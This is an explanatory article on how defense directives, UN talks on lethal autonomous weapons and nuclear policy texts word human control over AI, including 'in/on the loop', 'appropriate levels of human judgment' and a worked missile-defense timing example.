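# Words for human control over AI in defense directives, UN weapons talks and civilian law

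## The texts, their legal force and how to compare their wording

Policies on human control over AI concern the role people play when software helps to use force or make decisions about a person's life. The terms governments and campaigners use for that role have changed since about 2009, as weapons and office software have come to do more on their own. Some officials want a human "in the loop". The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", opponents of autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", and EU lawmakers chose "human oversight" for their AI Act.

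The phrases all sound similar and reassuring, but they differ considerably in what they require. Critics say governments have shifted from stricter phrases to looser ones while giving the impression that people remain in charge. Defenders of the looser phrases answer that no single rule can fit both a missile-defense battery and a welfare office. Judging between these positions requires knowing which tasks software can take over and what legal force each document has.

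### The steps that software can take over

A strike on a military target is a chain of steps. Somebody searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, selects it as the target, decides that the attack is lawful and worth making, fires, and checks the result. Administrative decisions follow a similar chain. An official handling a claim for disability benefit collects the records, assesses them against the rules, decides, and starts or refuses the payment.

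Software can do any of these steps and leave the rest to people. A radar may classify incoming aircraft while an officer fires by hand, or an officer may pick the target while the missile guides itself there. In the benefit office, a program may compute a risk score for a clerk to read, or it may send the refusal letter without any human review. So asking whether a system "is autonomous" is not much use without specifying the step.

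Each step can also be automated to different degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level one, the person makes every decision and the computer only carries out the order. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it picks the action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level ten, the computer decides whether to act at all and whether to tell the person afterwards.

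If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead at level six of the scale but not at level five.

A single number for a whole machine can mislead, though, because the same weapon may be at level ten for steering and level five for firing. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were building a mechanical arm that an operator could program to take a nut off a bolt, start with one button, and stop by pulling on the control stick. The operator gave up control of each movement but kept the power to interrupt. Whether that counts as "control" depends on whether one cares about directing each movement or being able to stop the arm.

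### What each kind of text binds

A military directive is an order from a ministry to its own people. Under the Department of Defense's *Standards for DoD Directives (DoDDs)*, the Pentagon reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary of Defense or the deputy. Staff have to obey them. The same leadership can also rewrite them without a vote in Congress, and outsiders generally cannot go to court over a breach. Within those limits the language is exact. Drafters who follow the Department of Defense's *Writing Style Guide*, in a version from the middle of the last decade, write "must" for a mandatory action, "will" for an action required in the future, and "may" or "can" for one that is allowed but optional. (The current edition, the Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025), bears the department's new name.)

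A treaty creates binding obligations between the states that join it. Here too, drafters signal their intention with verbs. The United States, citing a standard handbook, wrote in a submission to the UN's International Law Commission that most states use "shall", "agree" and "undertake" when they mean to conclude a treaty, and other words when they do not. No rule requires this wording, and no "magic phrase" makes a text binding, as the US Coast Guard put it in an instruction on international agreements. Still, binding language anywhere in a document may count as evidence that its drafters intended a treaty. Use of the word "agreement" also varies. US officials avoid it for non-binding texts, whereas *Memoranda of Misunderstandings Part II*, published by Völkerrechtsblog, discusses guidelines that apply it to treaties, political commitments and contracts.

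In a political declaration, states announce what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty to do it. Human Rights Watch argued in a *Written Submission* (2019) on explosive weapons in towns and cities that such declarations still carry significant weight because they set standards for conduct and clarify existing law. The organization was helping to shape a declaration at the time, so it had reason to favor them. In 2023, the US State Department published a text of this kind, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The trade network Potomac Officers Club reported it as *New State Department Guidance Covers International Military AI Use*. The headline confuses a declaration with guidance, but the article made clear that the declaration is not legally binding.

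Guidance, in the strict sense, is an authority's explanation of how it interprets an existing rule. It helps people comply and can show how a regulator is likely to act, but the duty comes from the rule itself. US agencies that write guidance often avoid "must" except where they restate a legal requirement. A regulation, by contrast, has the force of law. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, to companies and public bodies as well as governments, and authorities can fine those who break it. The main difference between the civilian and military halves of the subject is that an official in a European welfare office works under a law that courts can enforce, while much of the international wording on weapons is in documents that no court applies.

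### The UN convention and its expert group

Most of that international wording comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 as a framework (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). It aims to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its five protocols contain the specific rules, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties, which now number 128, called informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2013. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every party may attend the GGE, and so may other states, international organizations and NGOs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,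 lists only ten days of sessions for 2026.

The parties decide by consensus, which requires only that no state formally objects, as *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains. A government that disagrees with a text can let it pass and record its reservations, or "dissociate" itself from particular paragraphs. In July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from parts of a UN report on cybersecurity over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, and the report still passed by consensus.

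Because the CCW works by consensus, a single objection can block a decision. Some states, Mexico among the most vocal, call this a veto. Others think that rules on weapons are worth little unless the states that hold the weapons accept them, and Ebo and Prizeman credit the consensus rule with keeping militarily significant states in the CCW. When the convention's talks stalled on anti-personnel mines and later on cluster munitions, groups of states negotiated treaties outside it. The rules for the 1997 mine conference in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

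Delegates discussing autonomous weapons have argued as much about the kind of text as about its content. By 2018 they were considering four options: a treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new legal measures. Their later mandate left the choice open, asking the GGE to formulate, by consensus, elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, but US officials also use the term for non-binding texts. The chair described the task to delegates as "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the opening of the August session. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years and again put off the choice between a binding and a non-binding text, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

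A GGE report creates no treaty duties, even when it is adopted by consensus. It does supply what diplomats call "agreed language", wording that later negotiators can reuse without arguing it out again. On the last day of the September 2026 session, Türkiye's delegate said that the text did not in itself create new legal obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Where the text contained the word "must", Türkiye took this to reflect duties that each state already had. This reading matters for Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a central treaty of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict. It is one government's reading, and others may hold that some of these duties bind every state as custom. In a Pentagon directive, "must" is an order to staff, while in a GGE report it may only repeat a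 duty that some states have and others do not.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), one of a series of drafts, gives the group's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other parts that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon that can do this still meets the definition if a person set the target parameters beforehand, and it does not matter how the weapon steers or finds its way home. In September 2026 the chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers had in mind.

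### Six questions for comparing two wordings

Suppose that negotiators have two versions of a clause in front of them, both invented here:

- Version A: "The commander must approve each strike by an autonomous weapon before launch, and an outside inspector must review the approvals every year."
- Version B: "States should exercise appropriate human judgment over the effects of autonomous weapons throughout the life of the weapon."

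Either could appear under the heading "human control". Six questions bring out the differences.

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty? | The commander | States |
| How strong is the verb? | "must" | "should" |
| What do people control: the machine, its effects or the decision? | The decision to strike | The effects |
| When? | Before each launch | At any time from design to disposal |
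| How much? | One approval per strike | Whatever is "appropriate" |
| Who checks? | An outside inspector, yearly | Nobody named |

Version B is looser than version A on the verb, the amount and the checking. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for a duty on "states" than for a duty on the officer who gives the order, though the duty on states does reach ministries and procurement offices that version A leaves out. Version B covers a longer period, including design and testing, when engineers settle much of what a weapon will later do, and a diplomat could fairly defend it on that ground. A commander who approves every strike after a two-second glance complies fully with version A, because the clause does not specify the time or information an approval requires.

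Qualifiers such as "appropriate" do not make a duty empty. A doctor has a real duty to give appropriate treatment because other doctors, and ultimately a court, can judge what was appropriate. Under version B, each state would judge that for itself. Comparisons of wording should therefore consider both how much control is required and who checks it, because a vague standard with a strong checker may demand more than a precise standard that nobody enforces.

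The document's legal force matters in addition to the six answers. The next minister could revoke Version A if it were in an internal order. A treaty containing Version B would be hard to undo, and courts or other governments might give its soft wording a more specific meaning over time.

### Three meanings of "weakened"

Critics who say that new wording has "weakened" human control may mean that a government replaced a stricter text that was in force. If a ministry deletes a rule that commanders must approve every launch, for example, commanders lose that duty. Anyone can check this kind of claim by comparing the old directive with the new one.

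Another common complaint is that the final text fell short of an earlier draft or of what campaigners had asked for. This shortfall doesn't remove an existing duty. A delegation that accepts "should" in place of "must" gives up something it hoped for. The GGE's drafts have carried a warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. The loss can still matter because a soft phrase, once agreed, may be the starting point for the next negotiation, though Ebo and Prizeman note that states sometimes contest language they once accepted. Outsiders can follow much of the GGE's bargaining through its documents. UNODA's page for 2026 lists rolling texts from December and June, two drafts of the final report, and further suggestions from the chair.

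Human control can weaken as machines change, even if the wording of a rule stays the same. If a rule requires an officer to approve each target, the officer can study every proposal when there are four a day, but not when there are four hundred. A rule that applies only to weapons that select targets without human intervention does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer almost never rejects a recommendation. Comparing texts will not reveal this weakening, so someone has to observe how people work with the systems.

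## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The oldest of these phrases come from control engineering, where a loop is a repeating cycle of measurement and correction. A thermostat reads a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. A person can do some of these steps. A pilot who watches the altimeter and moves the stick to keep the aircraft level is in the loop, and no corrections are made if the pilot stops.

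When an autopilot takes over the corrections, the pilot sets the altitude, watches the instruments and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and "on the loop" is a military nickname for it. The operator of the MIT arm that took nuts off bolts had this kind of job.

Applied to weapons, the terms mean:

- In the loop: the system cannot act until a human approves the action.
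- On the loop: the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: the system acts with no human able to approve or stop the action in time.

"In the loop" corresponds to level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts only if a human approves, and "on the loop" corresponds to level six, where the weapon fires unless a human objects.

### The Air Force's forecast of 2009

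The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range plan for drones, explicitly equates the engineering term "supervisory control" with the military term "man on the loop" in one of its ten starting assumptions. The loop is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat in which the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. The plan predicted that by 2047 technology would shorten this cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds. Humans would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

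The planners also wrote that humans would keep the ability to override the system instantaneously, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast. A person needs about a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react to a light, so nobody could override a decision made in microseconds before it was complete. A person could still stop the mission or change its settings. The planners partly allowed for this, since they expected commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops.

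The Air Force was motivated by a shortage of crews as well as by speed. It wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to handle up to four aircraft at once during uneventful flying. Planners expected this to reduce the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 percent.

The Air Force plan does not give machines permission to kill, though critics sometimes read its "on the loop" sentence that way. It left that decision to political and military leaders, who would first have to settle who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. It also called for the ethical debate to take place soon, so that the technology would not be developed before the debate had happened. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan in February 2014, less than five years after it was issued.

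### The campaigners' three categories

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave campaigners their standard version of the three terms. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so "without any human input or interaction". Human Rights Watch presented this division as already in common use.

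It then qualified these definitions. The ban it wanted on "fully autonomous weapons" would also cover any weapon with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. In support, the organization cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favored lethal autonomous robots but wanted them to have a human override. He thought the oversight would be worthless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". So in 2012 an advocate of these weapons and their best-known opponents agreed that a person's formal position on the loop was not enough. Neither gave a threshold, such as a minimum number of seconds, below which supervision would be too limited to count.

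The Pentagon published its own definitions the same month. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) compared the two vocabularies and found that they did not match. The Pentagon called the campaigners' human-on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and their human-out-of-the-loop weapon an "autonomous weapon system", but it used the second term for supervised weapons as well. An official and a campaigner could therefore agree on everything a ship's defensive gun did and still disagree about whether it was "autonomous".

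### What the labels leave open

A mission contains many loops, and the same person can be in one and on another. Colonel Brandon Baker, then in charge of the Air Force's drone capabilities, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* that humans had to come "out of the loop" and move "on the loop." He was talking about flying, where one pilot would oversee a fleet of small drones that mostly flew themselves. A human would still be in charge of decisions on airstrikes. The same airman would thus be on the loop for flying the drones and in the loop for airstrikes. Baker's statement can sound alarming or comforting if only the part about flying or the part about airstrikes is quoted.

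Officials have also applied the terms to office work. In The Washington Times (2024), Colonel Matt Strohmeyer added a fourth label, "human-is-the-loop", for tasks that people do entirely by hand, such as collecting information from emails and phone calls for a set of slides. The newspaper's example of a human in the loop was Israel's Iron Dome, which detects rockets and predicts their paths before a human decides whether to launch an interceptor. Its example of a human on the loop was systems on some US Navy ships that detect, evaluate, track and fire on anti-ship missiles without a human order, though a human can override them. The terms also spread to civilian policy, and in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission used them for AI in general.

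The term "in the loop" doesn't specify how well the operator can check the software's output or how long they have to decide. In the Iron Dome example, the operator decides whether to intercept based on a path that software has calculated. An operator with no other source of information can refuse the interception but cannot really check the reason for it, and people tend to accept a machine's output anyway. An operator also counts as "in the loop" whether they have ten minutes to decide or two seconds.

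### Thirty missiles and one officer

Simple arithmetic shows when a person can no longer approve a system's actions and when they can no longer veto them. The figures here are assumptions chosen to make the sums easy and do not describe any real system.

A missile flies toward a ship at 600 meters per second, a little under twice the speed of sound. The ship's radar detects it at 30 kilometers. Software needs 4 seconds to track and classify it. The ship's interceptors fly at 1,000 meters per second and must hit the missile at least 6 kilometers from the ship.

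The missile would reach the ship 50 seconds after detection, but the officer has much less time than that. The missile crosses the 6-kilometer line after 40 seconds. An interceptor takes 6 seconds to get there, so the last useful moment to launch is at 34 seconds. The software has used the first 4. That leaves 30 seconds for a human decision. As a formula:

officer's time = (detection range − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − intercept distance ÷ interceptor speed − software time

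Thirty seconds is enough time for an officer to look at one missile's track, ask a colleague and press a button, but if 30 missiles arrive together, the officer has one second for each.

Suppose an officer needs 5 seconds just to find the track on the screen, read it and press the button to approve. One officer can then approve six interceptions. If the rule requires approval for every shot, the other twenty-four missiles come in unopposed. This is the practical case against putting a human in every loop, and it is a strong one for a ship under this kind of attack.

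An officer can supervise more engagements with a veto than by approving each one, because the correct engagements need no action. But the officer still has to look at each one to notice a mistake. At 2 seconds a glance, one officer can check fifteen in the time available. With thirty missiles on the screen, half of the engagements go ahead without anybody having looked at them, and for those the human is effectively out of the loop. The officer could order the whole system to cease fire, which takes no longer for thirty targets than for one. But few officers would do that on a suspicion, because it would leave the ship open to every real missile to prevent one error.

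The results are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Officer's time | Approvals possible (5 s each) | Checks possible (2 s each) | Time per missile if thirty arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m/s, detected at 30 km | 30 s | 6 | 15 | 1 s |
| 1,200 m/s, detected at 30 km | 10 s | 2 | 5 | 0.33 s |
| 600 m/s, detected at 15 km | 5 s | 1 | 2 | 0.17 s |
| 600 m/s, detected at 12 km | 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 s |

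Doubling the missile's speed cuts the officer's time by two-thirds, because the software and the interceptor still take the same time. Halving the detection range cuts it even more. Short detection ranges are a realistic problem, because a missile that skims the waves stays below the radar's horizon until it is close.

An operator cannot approve an attack on a single slow missile if the radar detects it nearer than 15 kilometers, and cannot veto one if the radar detects it nearer than about 13 kilometers. The missile travels between those distances in 3 seconds. Moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" therefore gains very little against one target, but it does help against large numbers of them.

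Whether approval is impossible also depends on the size of the crew. Thirty approvals at 5 seconds each would take one officer 150 seconds, but five officers could finish them in 30 seconds if each had a screen and a share of the targets. A navy that says approval is impossible may mean that it is impossible with the crew it is willing to put on board. The objection is fair for missiles detected at 15 kilometers, because the same rule would then require thirty officers.

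Leaving time for a veto can also mean giving up a second shot. The 30 seconds exist only if the software waits until the last useful moment before firing, but a captain would rather fire at once, to have time to fire again if the first shot misses. If the system launches as soon as it has classified the missile, the officer has no time to object before launch. The interceptor then flies for about 17 seconds before it meets the missile, and the officer can use those seconds only if the interceptor has a self-destruct command. Whether a human on the loop can stop anything therefore depends partly on whether the engineers build in a delay or a way to stop the weapon after launch.

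Even in the worst row of the table, somebody has to switch the system to automatic mode. That person can take minutes to decide and can limit the mode to a direction, a period and a type of target. Supporters of automatic defenses call this human control, exercised earlier. The argument is convincing on the open sea, where nearly everything approaching at 600 meters per second is a missile. It is weaker near an airport or a front line, because the person who switches the mode on does not know what will fly into the area ten minutes later.

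### What officials told the public

According to *Losing Humanity*, military officials around 2012 generally promised that humans would keep some supervision over lethal force. Their statements often left room for machines to make decisions about its use one day.

In February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke at a symposium organized by his office. On whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, he said, "I don't think that's possible anymore." According to The Washington Times, he promised in the same conversation that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and who takes responsibility for deploying it, and said that training would ensure this.

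Martell's promise is about who is accountable for the result. In the ship example, that is the officer who switched on the automatic mode, who may be fully accountable for thirty engagements without having had the chance to stop any of them. This accountability has some value, since an officer who expects an inquiry will be more careful about when to turn the system on. But it does not replace the power to intervene, and a listener who had heard a decade of assurances about humans in the loop might not notice that Martell was promising accountability instead.

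US policy had never required a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, so Martell had no rule to withdraw. The word "anymore" described a change in what was practical and in what officials were willing to admit. In that respect, the 2024 statement was more candid than the assurances it replaced.

### The nuclear exception

Officials kept using the strict phrase, "in the loop", in nuclear policy. In 2009, Air Force planners had singled out nuclear strike as a mission where the technology might arrive before the safeguards. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

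This goes further than a promise that the President will make the decision. "Informing" covers the warning and analysis that reach the President beforehand, and "executing" covers the officers who carry out the order. The word "critical" weakens the commitment because the review does not list which actions are critical, so the department itself judges which steps need a person.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar commitment the same year in a working paper for the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they wrote of "human control and involvement" rather than a human in the loop. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) nonetheless treats all of these texts as expressing the same idea, keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear command, control and communications.

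The United States then tried to spread the wording. The State Department presented a draft of its *Political Declaration* on military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the draft's nuclear clause, under which states "should maintain" human control and involvement wherever an action was "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. No other government publicly signed that draft.

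The version that other governments endorsed in November 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, does not mention nuclear weapons. Under its remaining, more general provisions, military AI should operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences. Steene and Jenks (2023) point out in their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that the second duty does not cover the use of these systems. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. The commentary does not mention the missing nuclear clause.

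*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that many of the new signatories did not want to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would treat the weapons as legitimate. Governments that oppose nuclear weapons altogether therefore helped remove a sentence about keeping humans in control of them. Other edits made the text stricter. The final version requires the methods and data behind military AI to be transparent as well as auditable, and adds a warning about automation bias. By March 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed it.

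Governments were not trying to back away from human control over nuclear weapons when the nuclear clause was deleted from the draft, and no nuclear power lost a duty, since the American, British and French commitments stood in other documents. But the deletion was still a loss. Depp regarded the clause as one of the most consequential in the draft and recommended taking it to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He expected resistance from Russia, which in his words "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control", and noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had made no statement on the matter.

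China moved first, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, while the American formula also covers informing and executing it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls the statement an encouraging precedent, but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. The network argues that, at a minimum, leaders would have to know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to disregard them.

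A month later Congress put its own wording into the defense authorization act for 2025. Section 1638, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The center summarized this as "meaningful human control", but Congress's phrase is narrower and easier to test. It requires a person to act, so a weapon cannot be launched just because nobody objected. The phrase is a plainer way of saying that a human must be "in the loop" when the order is carried out.

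The campaign group Encode, which helped draft the section, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. That claim is too strong because the section is titled "Sense of Congress", according to the legislation database ETO AGORA. Lawmakers use this form to state an opinion, not to create a duty that a court would enforce.

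| Text | Verb | Steps that need a human | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "will maintain" | Informing and executing the President's decisions | A policy statement of the Biden administration, which a later review can replace |
| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | "should maintain" | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Clause dropped in November 2023 |
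| US-China statement, November 2024 | "affirmed the need" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement without agreed details |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "should not compromise" | Executing the President's decisions | Enacted, as a sense of Congress |

### Why the line was easier to draw, and where it is thin

The missile example explains much of the difference. An air-defense officer has seconds to deal with many targets, while a president faces one decision, and the Nuclear Posture Review says that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation". The United States keeps the ability to launch while an attack is under way, but according to the review it does not depend on doing so, because its forces can survive a first strike and respond later. Keeping a human in the loop has little downside when the weapon can wait. The review was the Pentagon's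 assessment of its own forces, and a country with a smaller or more exposed arsenal might feel more pressure to launch quickly.

Nuclear states also had their own reasons to insist on human approval long before anyone worried about AI. They wanted to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches, and the review describes several layers of control for that purpose. A promise to keep a human in the loop mostly confirmed existing practice, and it reassured rivals, who would be in danger from a mistaken launch. By contrast, a ship under attack may sink if its defenses have to wait for human approval.

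The distinction is least clear at the informing stage, which is where the armed forces are adding AI. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, for analyzing "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. Scharre and Depp are less worried, writing in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on matters such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. Both accounts can be true, since a command can rely on AI to sort its data without the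 Pentagon making nuclear AI a priority. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the integration is under way without the safeguards to manage it.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that early-warning systems still depended on human operators to interpret the data as of November 2026. It also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Such a filter could prevent a catastrophe, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But it could also remove a real missile from the screen, or leave a false one there with a high score. The President would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons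 and officers would still have to carry out the decision, so the filter would satisfy both the US-China statement and Section 1638's rule on positive human actions. Only the 2022 review, through its word "informing", could cover the filter itself, and only if the Pentagon counts the filtering as "critical".

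## Appropriate levels of human judgment in US defense policy

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it never mentions a human "in the loop".

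In May 2017 the department corrected job titles and references in the directive without changing its rules. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a full replacement in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is 24 pages long, up from 15 in the original, according to Breaking Defense. Garamone (2023) nevertheless reported in the department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core "remains unchanged". The central sentence changed only from "shall be designed" to "will be designed", which is still a requirement in Pentagon drafting.

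The sentence requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. A weapon with a clear display and a cancel button could comply even if its crew ignored both. Other clauses require anyone who orders or carries out an attack to use the weapon with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment. The 2023 version also makes the heads of the services expressly responsible for designing weapons that meet the central sentence, a duty the 2012 version did not list.

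### Why "judgment", and why "appropriate"

The US government explained the word "appropriate" in a paper for the UN expert group in August 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the paper's main point, that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment." The appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

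A military would want this flexibility because a rule strict enough for an air strike on an apartment building would leave a ship defenseless against a missile attack, and one loose enough to let the ship defend itself would allow strikes on buildings after a one-second glance. The drafters wrote separate rules for some situations in the exemptions, but they left the general standard open.

Like "appropriate", "judgment" was a deliberate choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, it means that people are involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", which doesn't require manual control of the weapon. For example, a commander could study the intelligence, conclude that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, and release a weapon that finds its own target there. The commander would have made a judgment about using force, even though nobody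 controlled the weapon after launch.

A person can also have control without exercising judgment. A soldier who steers a missile by hand into a truck because a screen labels the truck as hostile has full control of the missile but has decided almost nothing. This is a good reason to prefer the word "judgment", but judgment is harder to check than control. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but has to rely on records or the commander's own account to assess how carefully a commander thought.

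The 2023 version of the directive makes the emphasis on planning explicit. In 2012, senior reviewers had to check that a weapon's design allowed human judgment "in the use of force". They now check that it allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so a decision made well before the attack clearly counts as human judgment.

The United States also argued that less manual control can save lives. In a March 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, it wrote that automated functions can help weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". That may well be true of a bomb that steers itself onto a bridge a pilot has picked, but it is less obvious for a weapon that has to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Only tests of the particular weapon can settle whether it reduces that risk.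 UN delegates were still divided over "control" and "judgment" in September 2026.

### A human in the loop was never the rule

Both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They also set out how the department may approve such a weapon, so they do not require a person to approve every target. The Congressional Research Service says that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

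Pentagon officials have nonetheless told the public for years that policy would always keep a human in the loop. A contributor to Providence (2024) had lost count of the panels at which military and civilian officials gave worried audiences this assurance, and wrote that it "is not now, nor has it ever been" department policy. Michael Horowitz, who had been in charge of updating the directive at the Pentagon, corrected the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025).

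In June 2026, despite the correction, an unnamed defense official cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such statement. Perhaps the official meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but in that sense a landmine also has a human in the loop, because a person laid it.

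The mistaken belief that the rules require human approval of every target may have affected practice. An officer who believes this is unlikely to propose a weapon that works without such approval. Practice could then be stricter than the rules, but only until the misreading is corrected.

### From "human operator" to "operator"

In 2023 the drafters removed the word "human" from several definitions. An autonomous weapon had been one that could attack without further intervention by "a human operator", a phrase they shortened to "an operator". "Human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised". The phrase "human control" had appeared once, in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires a person to keep control over the choice of targets. The drafters changed it to "operator control".

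This change has almost no legal effect, although it may look like a quiet removal of people from the policy. The 2012 glossary defined an operator as "a person who operates a weapon system", and the 2023 glossary still defines an operator as a person but widens the last part to "a platform or weapon system". The central sentence also still contains the words "human judgment". However, the policy now relies more on the glossary to establish that an operator is a person. If a later version allowed software to count as an operator, the meaning of all these definitions would change at once.

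One of the more important changes to the glossary in the 2023 version is a definition of "specific target groups." A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and avoids the strictest review, if it attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The 2012 version did not define the term, so an official could have argued that it covered "all enemy tanks of this model." Under the 2023 definition, it covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

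The revised directive also qualifies the duty to minimize failures, which now means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". No army could accept a duty to avoid every error whatever the effect on its missions, so some qualification was always implied. But the department decides which levels of risk are acceptable, much as it decides which levels of human judgment are appropriate.

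### Which weapons avoid senior review

Three of the department's most senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some categories are exempt and go through the ordinary procurement process instead. The exemptions determine what the directive means in practice, and the 2023 version changed them. The following weapons are invented, to show how:

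| Weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on one tank column picked by an operator | No senior review | No senior review |
| A drone that searches a wide area for any launcher of a certain model | Review, unless officials treat the model as a "specific target group" | Review |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking its own crewed ship | No senior review | No senior review |
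| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | Review | No senior review |
| A drone that picks its own targets after losing its radio link | Review | Review |

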